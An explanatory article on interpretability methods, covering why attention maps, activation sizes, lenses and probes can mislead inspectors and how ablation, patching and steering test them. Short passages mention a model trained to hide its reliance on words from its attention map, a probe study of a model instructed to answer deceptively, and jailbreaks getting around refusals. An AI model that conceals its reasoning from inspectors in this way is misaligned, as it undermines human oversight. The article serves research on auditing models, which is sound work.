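# Why intuitive readings of a model's internal quantities mislead inspectors, and how to test them

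## What an inspector can read inside a model, and what makes a reading an explanation

Interpretability research studies how a neural network turns its input into its output, using the numbers the network computes along the way. Anyone who has the network's files can print all of these numbers. Most mean nothing to a human reader, but a few seem easy to interpret: the weight the network gave to each word, the size of an internal signal, the vocabulary words closest to an intermediate state, and the accuracy with which a small classifier recovers some property from that state. Researchers and auditors who inspect models often treat such a number as the reason for the model's behaviour. They are sometimes right, but to find out, they need to run an experiment in which they change the number and observe what the model does.

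A film review shows how easily a reader can take a number inside a model as the reason for its output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained a network to sort reviews into positive and negative. It gave a review that called the film "a waste of time" a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. The network's attention mechanism gives each word a share of a fixed total, then averages the words' information according to those shares. When each word is coloured by its share, "waste" stands out, and a reader concludes that this word decided the verdict, which is the conclusion Jain and Wallace tested.

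The conclusion is a claim about cause. Jain and Wallace call an explanation faithful if it gives the reason the model made its prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), contrasts this with a plausible explanation, which merely seems reasonable to a human. "Waste" is a very plausible explanation, since a person asked to justify the same verdict would probably point to the same word. But that plausibility comes from the reader's knowledge of English, and the explanation would be just as plausible if the network had reached its score in some other way.

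### One forward pass of a transformer

Jain and Wallace worked mainly with a recurrent network, an older design with a single attention step. Current language models are mostly transformers, which have many attention steps in every layer. A forward pass is one run of a transformer from input text to output scores.

The pass begins by splitting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool that lets non-specialists look inside language models, gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running state that every layer reads from and adds to.

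Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between positions. To update one position, a head computes a score for that position and every earlier one, never a later one, and converts the scores into shares between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. These shares are the attention weights. The head also computes a value vector for each position, which holds the information it would take from there. Its result at position *i* is the weighted sum

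a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aᵢvᵢ

where each *a* is an attention weight and each *v* a value vector. One more matrix converts this sum into the format of the residual stream, and the head adds it there. The weight is thus only one of two factors in what a position contributes. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, make this point in general form: the weights alone leave out the magnitude of the vectors they multiply.

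The other part of the layer is a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Its units are called neurons. The model also adds the block's output to the residual stream. After the last layer, the stream at any position is the token's starting vector plus the output of every head and every feed-forward block at that position. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns this vector into one score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. The model converts the logits into probabilities, uses them to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

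Layers only add to the stream, and the unembedding is linear apart from a rescaling step, so a logit splits into one contribution per component, called the component's direct effect. The component's total effect can be quite different, because later layers also receive its output and may amplify it, cancel it or do nothing with it.

The legible numbers come from different places along this route.

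| Reading | Where the inspector takes it | Usual conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | Inside one head, before the multiplication by value vectors | This word mattered |
| Size | The length of the residual stream vector or of one component's output, or the strength of a feature (a labelled direction that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, found in the activations) | This is important here |
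| Lens | The residual stream at an intermediate layer, multiplied by the unembedding as if it were the final state | The model is considering this word |
| Probe | Activations at one layer, fed to a small classifier that the inspector trained on labelled examples | The model represents this property |

None of these readings changes anything in the run. Each is a copy of some numbers, usually from partway through, and does not record what the later layers did with them. Lenses and probes also apply computations that the model does not apply at that point. A probe uses weights that are not part of the model, and a lens uses the model's unembedding. Barez and colleagues note that the unembedding fits the format of the last layer and that intermediate layers may organise their information quite differently.

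### Decodable, similar to the output, used

An inspector who takes one of these readings may be making any of three claims. The first is that the information is decodable, meaning that some outside method can recover it from the activations. The second is that the internal state already resembles the output the model is going to produce. The third and strongest is that the model uses the information, so that changing it inside the model changes the behaviour in the way the reading predicts. Only the third claim makes the reading an explanation, because only it explains why the model behaves as it does.

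A toy circuit shows how the three differ. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) imagine a two-layer model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Only two components affect this completion. An attention head in the first layer copies the vector for "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the mixture of the two words and raises the logit for "Prize".

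To extend their example, suppose the vector for "Nobel" also records that the word has a capital letter, and that the neuron does not respond to this part of the vector. A probe at the position of "Peace" could recover the capitalization with perfect accuracy, but this information does not make "Prize" more likely, and deleting it would not change the output.

The model could also contain two more components. One in the first layer writes a strong push towards "Prize" at the position of "Peace", and one in the second layer detects that push and subtracts the same amount. A lens placed between the layers would put "Prize" at the top of its list, and the model does go on to produce "Prize". Yet if someone removes the push, the subtraction disappears with it, and the original neuron still delivers "Prize". The lens would have predicted the output correctly by reading a push that did not help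 produce it. This possibility is a problem for anyone who validates a lens by checking how often its top word matches the model's answer.

A model can also use an internal quantity that does not resemble the word it helps produce. In the original circuit, before these additions, the model cannot produce "Prize" without the copied "Nobel". But between the layers nothing has yet raised the logit for "Prize", so a lens applied there need not list it. Lincroft and colleagues warn of both problems in real models. Later layers may overwrite a word that ranks highest at layer 10, and information that the model relies on may never appear among the top words.

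In real models, too, a probe can recover information that the model's answer doesn't reflect. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers disturbed the activations of OLMo language models while the models processed short lists of sentences, then asked the models where the disturbance was. A linear probe could recover the location even in runs where the model answered wrongly. The disturbances were artificial, and the test scored nine candidate labels instead of free text, so the finding may not carry over to ordinary computation.

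### Three ways to change a quantity

Claims about use need an intervention, and three kinds are common.

Ablation removes a component or a direction. In the versions Heimersheim and Nanda describe, the experimenter overwrites the activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset, then checks whether the behaviour breaks. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used ablation to test a probe that reads truth and falsehood in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the activations into features and ranked them by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to each. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per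 cent, and random features 1 per cent. But removing the probe-only features moved the probe's reading about five times as far as removing the shared features did, so an inspector watching only the probe would have picked the wrong features as important.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the model computed on a different input. Lincroft and colleagues used one prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another about the Colosseum. The model normally completes the Colosseum prompt with "Rome". When they copied the layer 20 state above the token "Tower" into the same layer of the Colosseum run, the output changed to "Paris". A lens applied to that state had ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. The lens's top word fit the state's connection to France, but it was not the word the state caused the model to produce.

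Steering adds a direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to a model's activations as it runs. If the direction carries the information the inspector thinks it does, the model's behaviour should shift accordingly. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested this with directions taken from probes in six Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. Unusually, Xun measured three properties side by side: whether a probe could read a variable inside the model, whether the model's answer scores carried that variable, and whether steering along the probe's direction moved those scores.

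The three measurements gave different results. From the earliest point tested, the probes scored at least 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The largest model's answer scores started at about 0.52 and reached 0.91 only at the end of training. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effect of steering could not be distinguished from that of random directions. Steering made the answers significantly worse in four of the other five and improved them in one. That one improvement is weak evidence, since a threshold of two standard deviations would produce about two false positives in 48 tries.

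There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, probes that succeed almost perfectly so early in training may be picking up something close to the surface of the prompt, which would make the variable easy to read but perhaps a poor candidate for use. Second, Xun pushed in only one direction at one place. A larger push within the range tested did no better, but Xun concludes only that a direction good for reading a variable need not be good for changing it, not that steering is impossible.

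### Which evidence supports which claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) summarises as seeing, doing and imagining. Association concerns what an observer can infer about one thing from seeing another, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Intervention concerns what happens if someone acts, such as whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened if a past case had been different, such as whether yesterday's headache would have passed without the aspirin. Evidence from one level does not in general settle a question at a higher one.

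Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this scheme to interpretability, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as their main example. Suppose a pattern of activations in one layer predicts well whether the model will refuse. This association shows that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. Similarly, they take a probe's 92 per cent accuracy at detecting sentiment to show only that sentiment is decodable from the activations the probe reads.

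If an experimenter overwrites those activations and the refusal rate changes, the evidence is interventional. It supports the claim that changing these activations changes refusal under the conditions tested. It still does not show that the effect will hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's refusals), or that these activations are the model's only refusal mechanism, since other routes through the network may also produce refusals.

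The counterfactual level concerns a single run. For example, if a model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", would it have produced "Rome" if layer 5 had held the values from a prompt about the Colosseum? Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps. The first is to infer from the actual run the unrecorded factors that shaped it, the second is to make the change, and the third is to recompute the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary patching performs only the second step, and that most claims in the field that sound counterfactual are claims about interventions.

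This objection seems too strict for narrow claims about specific activation values. A network that runs without random sampling has no unrecorded factors, because the prompt and the weights determine everything it computes, so rerunning the same prompt with the new values at layer 5 answers the question for that prompt. The objection is much stronger when the claim is about a concept. The condition "if the model had not taken the tower to be in France" does not specify a set of activation values, so someone has to supply a theory of which activations carry that belief before a rerun can count as an answer.

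Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as asserting more than the method had established. The figure is rough because a language model made the initial annotations, under human oversight, and because the scheme counts verbs such as "encodes" as causal even where they may just be the field's usual wording.

All four readings in the table above are associations. They can show that information is decodable or that an internal state resembles the output, but not that the model uses the information. The reader of the film review made an even stronger, counterfactual claim, that the review's score would have been different without "waste". The coloured picture cannot settle this because it records only a single run. Deleting "waste" and rerunning the network tests whether the word mattered to the score. Keeping the word but moving its attention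 weight elsewhere tests whether the weight was a sign that the word mattered.

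## Checking an attention map

An attention map looks like a ranking of reasons, so people usually assume that the words with the highest weights are responsible for the output. The main debate over this assumption took place in 2019 and 2020 and relied on experiments with text classifiers far simpler than current language models. Those experiments are easier to follow than later ones because such a classifier has only one attention step, and therefore one map.

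The recurrent network in Jain and Wallace's main experiments reads a text forwards and backwards and produces one vector per word, called a hidden state. The attention step takes a weighted average of these hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. An inspector sees the weights printed over words, but the network applies them to the hidden states. Because the network has already read the whole text in both directions, the hidden state at "waste" may hold information about any other word in the review.

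### Comparing the map with other measures of importance

If the reading is right, the map should roughly agree with other measures of how much each word matters. Jain and Wallace compared it with two such measures. The gradient measures how fast the prediction changes when a word's input changes very slightly and the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out measures how far the prediction moves when the network runs again without the word.

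They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs in the text. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Four words make six pairs, so two rankings of four words that differ on one pair score (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

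On IMDB film reviews, attention and gradient had an average tau of 0.37. Ignoring ties, this means they put a little over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half expected by chance. On a second task, telling baseball posts from hockey posts in the 20 Newsgroups collection, tau was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other, barely better than chance. Comparing attention with leave-one-out gave similar figures, about 0.30 on IMDB and between 0.05 and 0.14 on 20 Newsgroups.

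Jain and Wallace then replaced the recurrent part with a much simpler one that processes each word separately, so each hidden state contains information about only one word. In this averaging network, tau between attention and gradient rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. Both networks had the same kind of attention step, so the mixing of words before that step likely caused the recurrent network's poor agreement.

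Neither gradients nor leave-one-out gives the true account of what a network uses, as the paper acknowledges, but the two generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention. A more difficult problem is that tau counts every pair of words equally. Most words in a long review do not matter, and the order in which two measures rank them is noise. Jain and Wallace reply that this noise should also have lowered the averaging network's figures, and it did not. Their reply seems right, but it leaves open whether the network relied most on the few darkest words on the map, which are the ones an inspector usually reports.

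### Moving the weights

The weights could still affect the prediction despite a weak correlation, so Jain and Wallace also changed them directly. They kept the hidden states fixed, randomly shuffled the weights among them 100 times per text, and took the median change in the prediction. For the "waste" review, the median change was 0.006. Across their datasets, they found many texts in which one word had a large weight but shuffling the weights changed the prediction little.

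For each text, they also searched for the map that differed most from the original while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical maps and about 0.69, its maximum, for maps with no highlighted words in common. For many texts, the search found a map close to that maximum. For the film review, it found a map that highlights "was", and the score stayed at 0.01. An inspector who saw only this second map would have had to attribute the very negative score to that word.

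The one clear exception was a task in which the network had to recognise patients with diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When it predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a great deal, and a very different map was hard to find by search. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these summaries are near-certain signs of diabetes, so the prediction falls sharply when those words lose their weight.

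Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explained why the weights could move so freely elsewhere. The final layer is linear and the weights sum to 1, so the network's output score is

a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ

where *a* is an attention weight and each *s* is the score the network would give if all the attention went to that one hidden state. If every *s* is about the same, the weighted average is about the same too, whatever the weights are. In the recurrent networks this was close to what they found. On a set of news articles, a single hidden state by itself gave an average probability of 0.89 to the predicted class, where 0.5 would mean undecided. The recurrent part had already spread the verdict across the whole text, neutral words included, before the attention step ran.

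Tutek and Šnajder then trained versions of the network that keep each hidden state close to the vector for its own word. On IMDB, one version classified almost as well as the original, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 87.1 out of 100 against 88.3. But shuffling its attention weights lowered the score by 43 points, compared with 13 for the original. The weights clearly matter more in the new network, which makes its map a better candidate for an explanation, although Tutek and Šnajder do not consider the change sufficient. The 13-point drop also shows that, over the whole dataset, shuffling did some harm even in the original network.

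Adding layers had the opposite effect. In preliminary tests with ordinary networks on IMDB, shuffling lowered the score by 13.4 points with one recurrent layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. Transformers mix words differently, so these figures do not transfer directly, but they are no reason to expect deeper networks to have more trustworthy maps.

### Removing what the map highlights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) gave attention an easier test. They asked only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, not which words each hidden state reflects. They set one hidden state's weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

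Their main results on single removals come from a network whose last attention step assigns weights to sentences, typically ten or fewer per document. In 8 to 12 per cent of documents, depending on the dataset, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the predicted class, while removing another sentence at random did not. The reverse happened in fewer than 3 per cent. A high weight is therefore some evidence that a sentence affected the prediction, but in 84 to 90 per cent of documents neither removal changed the class.

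That last figure is weaker evidence against the attention map than it looks. Serrano and Smith point out that several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify its topic. The most attended sentence could then have contributed to the network's verdict even though the verdict would be the same without it.

To get around this, they removed items one after another, in order of ranked importance, until the network's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random one and with one based on gradients, here the rate at which the network's confidence in its decision changes with each attention weight. Attention often beat the random order. But in every network that mixed words before the attention step, the gradient ranking changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking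 did. In networks with no mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Jain and Wallace found the same pattern with their averaging network, using a different kind of test, so the explanation by mixing looks fairly solid.

### The case for attention maps

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed the conclusions drawn from the altered maps. In a trained network, the weights come from a component trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace replaced that component's output with weights they chose separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce such maps. The average IMDB review in their data has 179 words, which the network reduces to a single number, so it is hardly surprising that many different weightings lead to the same number.

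In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that "explanation" has several senses. Some researchers want only a plausible explanation. In that sense, a second explanation does not refute the first, and only a study with people can show how good either is. Others want to see into one part of the model, which an attention map allows by construction. Still others want a faithful explanation, and here Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that very different maps with the same prediction would be a problem if a trained network can produce them. An inspector who says that a word mattered is claiming to have a faithful explanation. The argument about meanings therefore does not support the inspector's claim, though the argument about trained networks might.

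They proposed four tests of when attention matters. The table gives F1 scores for two of them on the four datasets where they ran both.

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews (SST) | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
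| Word by word, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, weights copied from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, weights copied from a network trained to have different maps | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simplest test is to retrain the network with all attention weights frozen at the same value. If it performs just as well, it does not need attention, and its map cannot explain much. On two news datasets, including 20 Newsgroups, performance fell by less than 0.01, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets as useless for the debate. This removes some of the most striking evidence against attention, since the correlations were lowest on 20 Newsgroups. Performance fell most on the diabetes task, where moving the weights had changed the prediction.

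Another test measures how much attention maps vary when the same network is trained eight times from different random starting points. The maps hardly changed on the short film reviews, but they changed a lot for patients without diabetes. This makes it less impressive that a deliberate search could find different maps for those patients. But if retraining gives a different map for the same patient and the same prediction, an inspector can treat the map as, at best, an account of one particular network.

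The test in the lower half of the table used a small network that processes each word in isolation and forced it to use attention weights copied from the recurrent network. The small network did better with the copied weights than with equal weights or weights it had learned itself, so the copied weights evidently pick out useful words.

Finally, they trained a second recurrent network to reproduce the first one's predictions while making its maps as different as possible. On IMDB, one such network reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, and still had an F1 score of 0.905. So trained networks can produce very different maps and still predict well. But the predictions shifted more for a given change in the maps than they had in the text-by-text search, so that search had exaggerated how much the weights can change without affecting the predictions. The word-by-word network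 also predicted poorly with the new maps on every dataset except anemia. On IMDB it did much worse with them than with equal weights.

The guide test shows that the original maps highlight words that predict the correct label, but a network could highlight those words and still reach its prediction by another route. The deliberately different network is a separate network that may really depend on different hidden states, so its existence does not show that the original did not use the words its own map highlights. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that the earlier experiments did not rule out attention as an explanation, but they do not establish that any given map explains a prediction, so an inspector still has to test the network at hand.

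Testing an attention map matters even more when the model's supplier may want the map to look harmless. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can give almost no attention to words it relies on, and that people who read the map concluded, wrongly, that those words had no influence.

### Attention in language models

In a transformer, it is harder even to identify the attention map. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 maps for every text. Many inspectors average them or pick one that looks meaningful. From the second layer on, each position also contains information from earlier positions, the same mixing that caused problems in the recurrent networks. Information that one head doesn't pick up may still reach the output through another head or the residual stream.

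Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested averaged attention by changing it. They used four small models: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B, and the versions of LLaMA-3.2 with about 1 and 3 billion parameters. They suspected that function words, by which they mean articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, relay context along a sentence. Some of their results fitted this idea. In OPT-1.3B, replacing the prepositions before a word usually hurt the prediction of that word more than replacing the same number of content words did.

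If function words help because of the attention they receive, giving them more attention should improve performance. Dangal and Shakya added a fixed bonus to the attention score of every function word, in all heads and layers, before the model converted the scores into shares. With the largest bonus, average attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16 to 24 per cent. GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B showed no significant improvement, and LLaMA-3B got worse by up to 5 percentage points. OPT-1.3B gained up to 2.8 points at short distances but lost up to 1.5 at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero.

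The researchers conclude that function words contribute through the information stored at their positions, not through the amount of attention they get. This may be true, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Both LLaMA results rest on two random seeds. The researchers checked the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90, where the bonus may have had less effect. They also applied the bonus equally to all heads, so harm in most heads could have hidden a benefit in a few specialised ones.

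The outcome measure is also a worry. The paper reports changes in "degradation", which it defines as the fall in average attention with distance. For this experiment, it gives no separate definition based on the model's predictions. If the outcome is itself an attention statistic, the result is weak evidence about the model's behaviour.

Dangal and Shakya also cite a retrieval test in which a model had to rank the right name above three distractors. They take it to show that a steeper fall in attention does not predict worse retrieval, but their strongest comparison seems to suggest that it does. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B, whose attention had fallen less, succeeded in 84 per cent of trials, while LLaMA-1B succeeded in 58.5 per cent.

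A smaller experiment gives a more direct example of attention not matching influence. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted a message into a model's context in one of five wordings and compared the attention each wording received with its effect on behaviour. A scrambled version full of unusual words received the most attention but had no effect. The only version that had an effect ranked third in attention. The comparison covers 36 matched cases and averages the heads of a single layer, so a different layer might have given a different ranking.

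*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studies a more practical case, a web agent built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step the agent receives a list of the actions available on a live web page and must choose one. In about a third of 2,071 steps, it chose something not on the list, often a search box the page did not have.

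To find out where these errors arise, the researchers recorded the largest weight each head gave to any token and compared valid steps with failed ones. The difference was greatest in the heads of layer 22. An inspector with only this comparison would probably have reported that the failure happens there. The researchers then added random noise to the output of one head at a time during valid steps and measured how far the probability of a valid choice fell. For most heads it fell only slightly, and no single head accounted for much of the effect.

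Interventions on several components at once did not reveal a simple mechanism either. The best one amplified all heads in layer 22 and halved the output of the feed-forward blocks in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9 per cent of failed steps and spoiled 2.4 per cent of valid ones. Layer 22 therefore plays some part, but most of the failures remain unexplained. The error could partly cause the difference in attention, because a model already about to name a search box that isn't on the list has no matching entry to attend to.

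The attention comparison was still useful for deciding where to look. With the same change to the feed-forward blocks, amplifying the ten heads that differed most in attention corrected 6.3 per cent of failures and spoiled 2.5 per cent of valid steps. Amplifying the ten heads that the noise test ranked highest corrected 4.5 per cent and spoiled 4.6 per cent. One possible reason is that testing heads one at a time misses those that work together or stand in for one another. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) likewise advises using attention maps to form hypotheses and interventions on heads to test them.

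### Checks to make on a map

An inspector should first record which layer and head the map comes from, or which ones it averages, and which position is attending. Averages need particular care because the first token often receives a large share of the attention, whatever that token is, and because a weight doesn't reflect the size of the value vector it multiplies. The inspector should then write down what should happen if the reading is true. For example, removing the highlighted word should change the output more than removing words with low weights.

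The easiest experiment is to remove the word from the input, or replace it with a neutral one, and run the model again, which requires no access to the model's internals. If the output doesn't change, the reason may only be that the same information appears elsewhere in the text. When Aghzal and colleagues corrupted the list of actions, the agent changed its choice only if the list was the sole source of that choice. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same item before and recovered it from the record of its earlier actions. The inspector should therefore look for other copies and remove them together.

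The inspector has to block attention to the word while leaving the word in place to test the weight rather than the word. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to do this for an earlier step in a model's written reasoning. The method sets the attention weights on that step to zero in all heads of a layer and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. It is approximate because later steps have already attended to the blocked step and may have copied the relevant information from it. If the output stays the same, the inspector can conclude that the model did not need to attend directly to the step from that point, but not that the step was irrelevant.

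If the claim concerns a particular head, the inspector should disable it and compare the damage with the damage from disabling random heads. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison by zeroing increasing numbers of heads whose patterns help a classifier tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, and doing the same to equal numbers of random heads. It tests 1,000 outputs that were originally right and 1,000 that were originally wrong, which helps distinguish heads that matter for correct answers from heads whose removal just disturbs the model. The result can also depend on what replaces the head's output.

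Some tools combine the map with a causal test, but their scores still need checking. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) scores each token by multiplying the measured effect of patching a head by the head's attention weight on the token and the length of the token's value vector. This is better than using the weight alone, because a head with no effect adds nothing to the score. But patching measures only the effect of the whole head, and how the score divides that effect among the tokens still depends on the map. The inspector should therefore confirm the top-scoring tokens by changing them one at a time.

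A low attention weight needs testing just as a high one does. Information about a word can reach the output through other positions, so a word with a low weight may still have determined the output. To check whether a model that screens job applicants ignores their gender, an inspector should change the gendered words and compare the outputs, even if the map shows almost no attention to those words.

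## Checking a claim based on size: norms, outlier dimensions and strongly active features

An attention weight doesn't include the length of the vector it multiplies, so an obvious improvement is to measure that length too. Inspectors often extend this idea to the whole network and assume that the large quantities inside it are the important ones, whether they are vectors, single coordinates of vectors, or the labelled features that sparse autoencoders find.

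The assumption has some basis, because a transformer works largely by adding vectors, and a long vector changes a sum more than a short one does. But later layers may cancel or not use what was added. A quantity may also be equally large on every input, and then it can't explain why the model treated two inputs differently.

### Weight times length

An attention head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight, so a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as the maximum weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

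Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, re-examined BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions and fills in missing words. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of its value vector, measured after the head's output matrix had transformed the vector.

Earlier researchers had found that BERT's heads give very large weights to the separator token at the end of each passage, but that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Separators contributed little because their vectors were short, which largely cancelled out the large weights and kept the product small. Across 992 Wikipedia extracts, the weight on a separator and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, where −1 would mean that more weight always goes with a shorter vector. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06.

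BERT also takes less from common words, which an inspector who looks only at weights would miss. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while a word's average weight had almost no relation to its frequency (0.06). But within a typical head, the lengths varied by only about 22 per cent around their average, so multiplying weights by vector lengths will not change the map much for most words. It mainly corrects the map at separators, punctuation and very common words.

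In a German-to-English translation system, Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales, and used the product to work out which German word each English word came from. The matches were closer to a reference alignment than those based on weights alone. But a large product doesn't guarantee a large effect on the output, because two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel, and later layers may not respond to a long vector's direction.

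### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so even when no token in the text is relevant, the head's attention has to go somewhere. It often goes to an attention sink, a token that attracts a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. In models that generate text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token.

Sinks tend to have short value vectors. In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the vectors' lengths in two diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill it in over many steps. The average length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream.

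These figures suggest that a sink contributes little relative to its attention weight, but a sink with enough weight can still contribute more than all the other positions combined. With LLaDA's averages, a sink that holds half the attention contributes a vector of length 1.18, while the other positions together could contribute up to 3.80. If the sink holds 90 per cent, it contributes 2.12 and the others at most 0.76. An inspector should therefore multiply the attention weight by the length of the value vector before concluding that a sink contributes little.

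A sink's contribution is uninformative mainly because it hardly changes. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, split the attention output of LLaMA2-7B into the part from sinks and the part from everything else. The part from sinks was nearly identical at every position and very similar across texts. It works like a bias term, the constant *b* in *y* = *wx* + *b*. A bright first token on an attention map is therefore poor evidence that the first word influenced a particular answer.

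Attention sinks can still help the model. Zhang and colleagues added a token solely to absorb attention, and their models improved on most benchmarks. One small model's score on a set of easy science questions rose from 44.7 to 55.5 per cent.

### Dimensions that dominate a comparison

The assumption about size also affects how inspectors compare whole vectors, usually with cosine similarity. This measure multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, adds the products and divides by both lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A single large coordinate can dominate the result. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a similarity of about 0.99, but without the first coordinate their similarity is 0.

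Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found such coordinates in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, all of which use vectors with 768 coordinates, or dimensions. These unusual coordinates are called outlier dimensions, and Timkey and van Schijndel call the ones that dominate similarity "rogue" dimensions. In XLNet's second-to-last layer, two randomly chosen tokens had an average similarity of 0.98, and one dimension supplied 99.6 per cent of it. In the last layer, dropping one dimension changed which pairs of tokens looked alike so much that the new similarities accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the old ones.

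Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether these dimensions also dominated the models' predictions, as they should if size showed importance. They set one dimension at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated similarity made almost no difference. The mismatch was milder in BERT, and rogue dimensions often mattered more than ordinary ones, but not nearly in proportion to their share of the similarity. Many of them mainly indicated whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text.

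Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each dimension by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. This made the similarities agree better with human judgements of word meaning in almost every layer. Subtracting the average was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the rogue dimensions there also varied a great deal. Large variation changes which pairs come out as most similar, while a large constant mostly raises all similarities together.

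### Huge values that hardly vary

The ablations by Timkey and van Schijndel cover only the last few layers, so they don't show that very large values can be removed harmlessly from earlier ones. In earlier layers, Sun, Chen and colleagues found very large values that the model cannot do without, which they call massive activations. Unlike an outlier dimension, which is large at many tokens, a massive activation is a single coordinate at a single token. For a short sentence, a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B holds about 40,000 values, of which at most four are massive. The largest is around 10,000 times the median. The massive values always occur in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

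Sun, Chen and colleagues changed these values once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the run continue. They measured accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests, and perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Change to the massive activations | LLaMA2-7B: perplexity on Wikipedia text | LLaMA2-7B: accuracy | LLaMA2-13B: perplexity on Wikipedia text | LLaMA2-13B: accuracy |
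|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

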